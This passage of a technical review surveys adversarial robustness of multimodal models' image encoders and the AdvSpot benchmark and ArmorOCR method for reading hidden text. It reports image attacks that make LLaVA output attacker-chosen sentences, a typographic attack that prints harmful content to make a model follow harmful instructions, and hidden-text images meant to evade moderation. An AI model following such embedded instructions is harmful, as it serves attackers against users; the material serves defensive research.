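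OpenFlamingo, another multimodal model with CLIP's encoder, does worse. FARE lowered its clean TextVQA accuracy from 23.8% to 18.6%, and the attack reduced it further to 2.9%. The model kept 16% of its clean score on TextVQA, compared with 31% on COCO captions and 46% on general questions.

Weak attacks can hide such losses, because a question often has several acceptable answers and an attack on one may leave the model giving another. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) compared an attack on one accepted answer with a stronger series of attacks that used several. At 8/255, LLaVA with the original encoder had a TextVQA accuracy of 6.52% under the single attack and 0% under the series. With FARE, the accuracies were 11.14% and 5.66%.

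### Does lost detail explain it?

Letters are often small, so reading should suffer most when an encoder loses fine detail. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) supports the premise that letters are often small. When image width increased from 224 to 336 pixels, LLaVA with the original CLIP encoder improved from 37.0% to 46.1% on TextVQA, but its accuracy on general questions rose by only five points. The figures for the two image sizes come from different test runs, but the robust models' TextVQA scores differed between the runs by at most 2.4 points.

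However, input resolution does not explain FARE's drop in accuracy. When Malik, Naseer and Khan retrained FARE at 336 pixels, its clean TextVQA accuracy was 28% below the original encoder's, about the same gap as at 224 pixels.

The encoder could still discard detail internally, since training teaches it to ignore small changes everywhere. If that were an unavoidable price of robustness, every robust encoder would read badly. Their results show otherwise (the attacked scores use the stronger series at 8/255):

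| Encoder | Adversarial training | TextVQA, clean | TextVQA, attacked | COCO, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | None | 42.86% | 0% | 121.30 |
| FARE | Two passes over ImageNet | 31.0% | 5.66% | 108.69 |
| AdvXL-H | Captioned web images, then ImageNet | 20.96% | 8.12% | 106.33 |
| AdvXLCLIP-H | Captioned web images only | 42.26% | 17.76% | 122.66 |

The most informative comparison is between the last two rows, where the encoder with extra adversarial training on ImageNet has half the TextVQA accuracy, both clean and under attack, but only a 13% lower caption score. AdvXLCLIP-H is larger than CLIP's encoder, but a version the same size as CLIP's still reaches 38.98% clean and 16.44% under attack. The two AdvXL encoders may also differ in input resolution, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled.

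Wang and colleagues obtained a similar result by adversarially training an encoder from scratch on captioned web images. With this encoder, LLaVA's clean TextVQA accuracy was 45.1%, one point lower than with the original CLIP at the same resolution. Under attacks of size 4/255, accuracy was 29.8%, almost three times the 10.2% with FARE. But training used more than five billion image samples, compared with fewer than three million for FARE.

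The narrow training data is therefore a better explanation than lost detail alone. ImageNet labels name objects, which lettering seldom helps to identify, whereas web captions often repeat words that appear in the picture. Fine detail may still matter within that explanation, because letters are fine details that training on object labels does little to preserve. Sorting the TextVQA questions by letter height would help to settle this, since loss of detail could not be the main cause if FARE's losses were just as large on big letters.

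Adversarial training of the whole multimodal model adds some protection, but only if the model already has a robust encoder. In Malik, Naseer and Khan's experiments with the original CLIP encoder, this training lowered LLaVA's average clean accuracy on four question sets from 54.5% to 36.5%, and accuracy under the strong attack was zero. With a robust encoder, it raised average accuracy under attack from 25.9% to 30.2%. In Wang's experiments, the strongest version of this training raised TextVQA accuracy under attack at 8/255 from 17.7% to 22.5% but lowered clean accuracy from 42.7% to 38.2%.

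### When the attacker has to write the words

An attacker may want the model to output a particular sentence, such as an invitation to visit a fraudulent website. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, Schlarmann and colleagues made LLaVA with its original encoder output each of six chosen texts on all 25 test images. When they replaced that encoder with FARE, trained at the same budget, the attack never succeeded. With a budget of 16/255, Wang and colleagues succeeded in 65% of attempts against FARE and 3.3% against their most robust model.

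They also noticed that at 16/255, perturbations against their own models began to contain visible parts of the target sentence. Attacks on robust digit classifiers had similarly begun to redraw the digit. But a multimodal model is supposed to read words in a picture, so it is not simply making an error when it reads a sentence that the perturbation spells out.

### AdvSpot

The opposite problem is text that people can read and models can't. Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ArmorOCR*, collected examples in a benchmark called AdvSpot. It has 383 images and 389 questions, covering 13 types of difficulty in five groups:

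- Poor image quality, from the camera or from later processing.
- Rotated, mirrored or tiny text.
- Stylised letters and unusual handwriting.
- Words formed from symbols, dots or lines.
- Text that blends into its surroundings through low contrast, an overlaid pattern or an AI-generated scene.

The group began with tens of thousands of real-world images. Two people independently marked and transcribed the text in each image, and the group kept only the regions where the two agreed. A large multimodal model then wrote a question about each region, and experts checked the questions in two rounds.

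The tested model has to give both the text and a box around it. Cao and colleagues score the box by its overlap with the correct one, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A box of the right size that is shifted sideways by a third of its width has an overlap of 50%.

The two scores distinguish misreading text from failing to find it. In a controlled experiment, the group made 500 pairs of images with the same words in the same places, one plain and one altered. Qwen3-VL-8B, an open multimodal model, read 99.4% of the plain versions correctly and 25.8% of the altered ones. For mirrored text, its accuracy fell from 99% to 2% but the average overlap stayed at 92%, so it found the words but could not read them. For text blended into AI-generated scenes, accuracy fell to 24% and overlap to 41%.

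### Outside the norm budget

AdvSpot's threat model differs from the one that FARE and PGD training address, in which an attacker starts from a clean image and may change each pixel by at most ε. An AI-generated landscape whose light and dark areas spell a word has no clean original to compare it with. Where an original does exist, the change can be far larger than ε. For example, mirroring black letters on a white page changes many pixels by all 255 levels, about 32 times a budget of 8/255.

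The attacker's purpose differs too. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* describes an attacker who alters the text recognised from a contract or invoice while the image looks unchanged to a human reader. The sender of an AdvSpot-style image wants people to notice the message but automated moderation to miss it.

PGD training and gradient penalties therefore give no direct guarantee on such images. Robustness within a norm budget can even be harmful for faint text. A page with letters four levels darker than the background lies within 4/255 of a blank page. A perfectly robust encoder at this budget would give both pages nearly the same features, so the language model could not read the letters.

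*Robust-LLaVA* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025) reports a related weakness in captioning. As the contrast of COCO photographs was reduced from the mildest to the most severe setting, the caption score fell by 31% with the original encoder and 94% with FARE. Increasing fog lowered the score by 14% and 84%, respectively. These results suggest that a norm-trained encoder would do badly on AdvSpot's low-contrast text, though no published experiment appears to have tested one on AdvSpot.

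Two experiments come closer by putting readable words in the picture. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) tested encoders on photographs of objects with misleading words attached. FARE and TeCoA encoders classified 31.6% of the objects correctly, fewer than ordinary CLIP. Maps of the image regions that influenced the answer showed that robust encoders were still sensitive to the added text. The lower accuracy does not prove that the words misled them more, because these encoders also recognise many ordinary objects less well.

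*Robust-LLaVA* tested LLaVA with an attack that prints harmful content in an image to make the model follow a harmful instruction. The attack succeeded 62% of the time with the original encoder, 56% with FARE and 45% with AdvXL-H. Poor reading may explain part of this apparent protection, since a model cannot act on words it fails to read. Poor reading can't explain all of it, because another robust encoder, Sim-CLIP, had almost the same clean TextVQA accuracy as AdvXL-H but an attack success rate of 56%.

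### How ArmorOCR learns from easier views

Simple transformations often reveal hidden text. Suppose each 8 × 8 block of a dotted image contains one black dot, which covers 16 pixels if the block is inside a letter and 8 if it is outside. Shrinking the image to an eighth of its width and height turns each block into one pixel, 25% black inside the letters and 12.5% outside, so the word appears in darker grey than its background. ArmorOCR trains a model to read the original image as accurately as the transformed one, so that images don't have to be transformed when the model is used.

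Real examples are scarce, so Cao and colleagues generated the training images. They blended words into scenes using an image generator with an add-on that makes light and dark areas follow a given pattern. They formed other words by varying the size of dots or the width of lines. They also laid dots, stripes or curves over ordinary text.

The first stage, self-distillation, uses 50,000 examples and two copies of Qwen3-VL-8B, a student and a frozen teacher:

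1. Resize, stretch, rotate, flip or compress the image, and let a larger model choose the version that is easiest to read.
2. Give the student the original image. It writes a short analysis and then its answer.
3. Give the teacher the chosen version, together with the correct text and hints about the type of image.
4. At each token of the student's response, compare the two models' probabilities for the next token.
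5. Update the student so that its probabilities move towards the teacher's.

Every token in the answer gets full weight, while a token in the analysis gets more weight when the teacher is more confident than the student. At the simplest setting, the analysis weight is the teacher's highest probability divided by the sum of both models' highest probabilities. If the teacher's is 0.9 and the student's is 0.3, the weight is 0.75.

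The second stage uses reinforcement learning on 70,000 examples. The model writes eight responses to each prompt, and training favours those that score above the others. There are four tasks, each with its own reward:

- Find a given text. The reward is the overlap of the boxes.
- Read the text in a given box. The reward falls with the number of wrong letters, so "horse" for "house" earns 0.8.
- Find and read all the text. The reward combines the share of the text found with the share of the answers that are right.
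- Answer a question about a region. The reward is 1 if the response contains the correct text and 0 otherwise.

### Before and after

Accuracy on AdvSpot rose from 29.8% to 46.8% after self-distillation and to 57.1% after reinforcement learning. Average overlap rose from 54.4% to 58.7% and then 63.2%. The share of questions with both a correct answer and an overlap of at least 50% rose from 24.7% to 46.0%. Gemini 3.6 Flash was the most accurate general model tested, at 47.6%. GPT-5.6 Sol located text slightly better than ArmorOCR, with 64.2% overlap, but answered only 22.9% of the questions correctly.

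The transformed views matter a lot. When the teacher received the original image with the same hints, the first stage reached only 34.7%. Ordinary supervised training on the same 50,000 examples reached 32.9%, so exposure to unusual images alone was not enough.

The gains are very uneven across the types of text:

| Type of text | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Blended into an AI-generated scene | 5.7% | 82.9% |
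| Formed from symbols | 0.0% | 68.6% |
| Formed from lines | 2.9% | 54.3% |
| Formed from dots | 23.3% | 63.3% |
| Under an overlaid pattern | 26.7% | 66.7% |
| Mirrored | 20.0% | 46.7% |
| Handwritten | 36.7% | 46.7% |
| Rotated | 48.6% | 54.3% |
| Tiny | 60.0% | 57.1% |
| Low contrast | 45.7% | 42.9% |
| Stylised letters | 30.0% | 26.7% |

The first six rows account for 101 of the net gain of 106 examples across all 13 types. Each fall in the last three rows is one example. ArmorOCR has therefore learned to read several kinds of visual pattern, but it reads small, faint or distorted text about as well as before. Its scores on three ordinary text-reading benchmarks also stayed about the same.

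Within those patterns, the skill carries over to new images. Cao and colleagues made 400 test images with generators, encodings and overlays not used in training. Accuracy on these images rose from 7.5% for the original model to 59.3% after training. Results on other collections were mixed. On AdvOCR, accuracy rose from 12% to 68% on synthetic images but only from 30% to 44% on real ones. On SmuggleBench, which tests the extraction of hidden text, the average score rose from 13.3% to 17.1%, and the score for AI-generated illusions reached only 8.2%.

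Nobody searched for images that ArmorOCR would misread, so these percentages are not robust accuracies in the sense used for PGD. An attacker with access to the model could generate several versions of a message and keep one that the model fails to read. At 59.3% accuracy, this would take about 2.5 attempts on average if failures were independent across versions.
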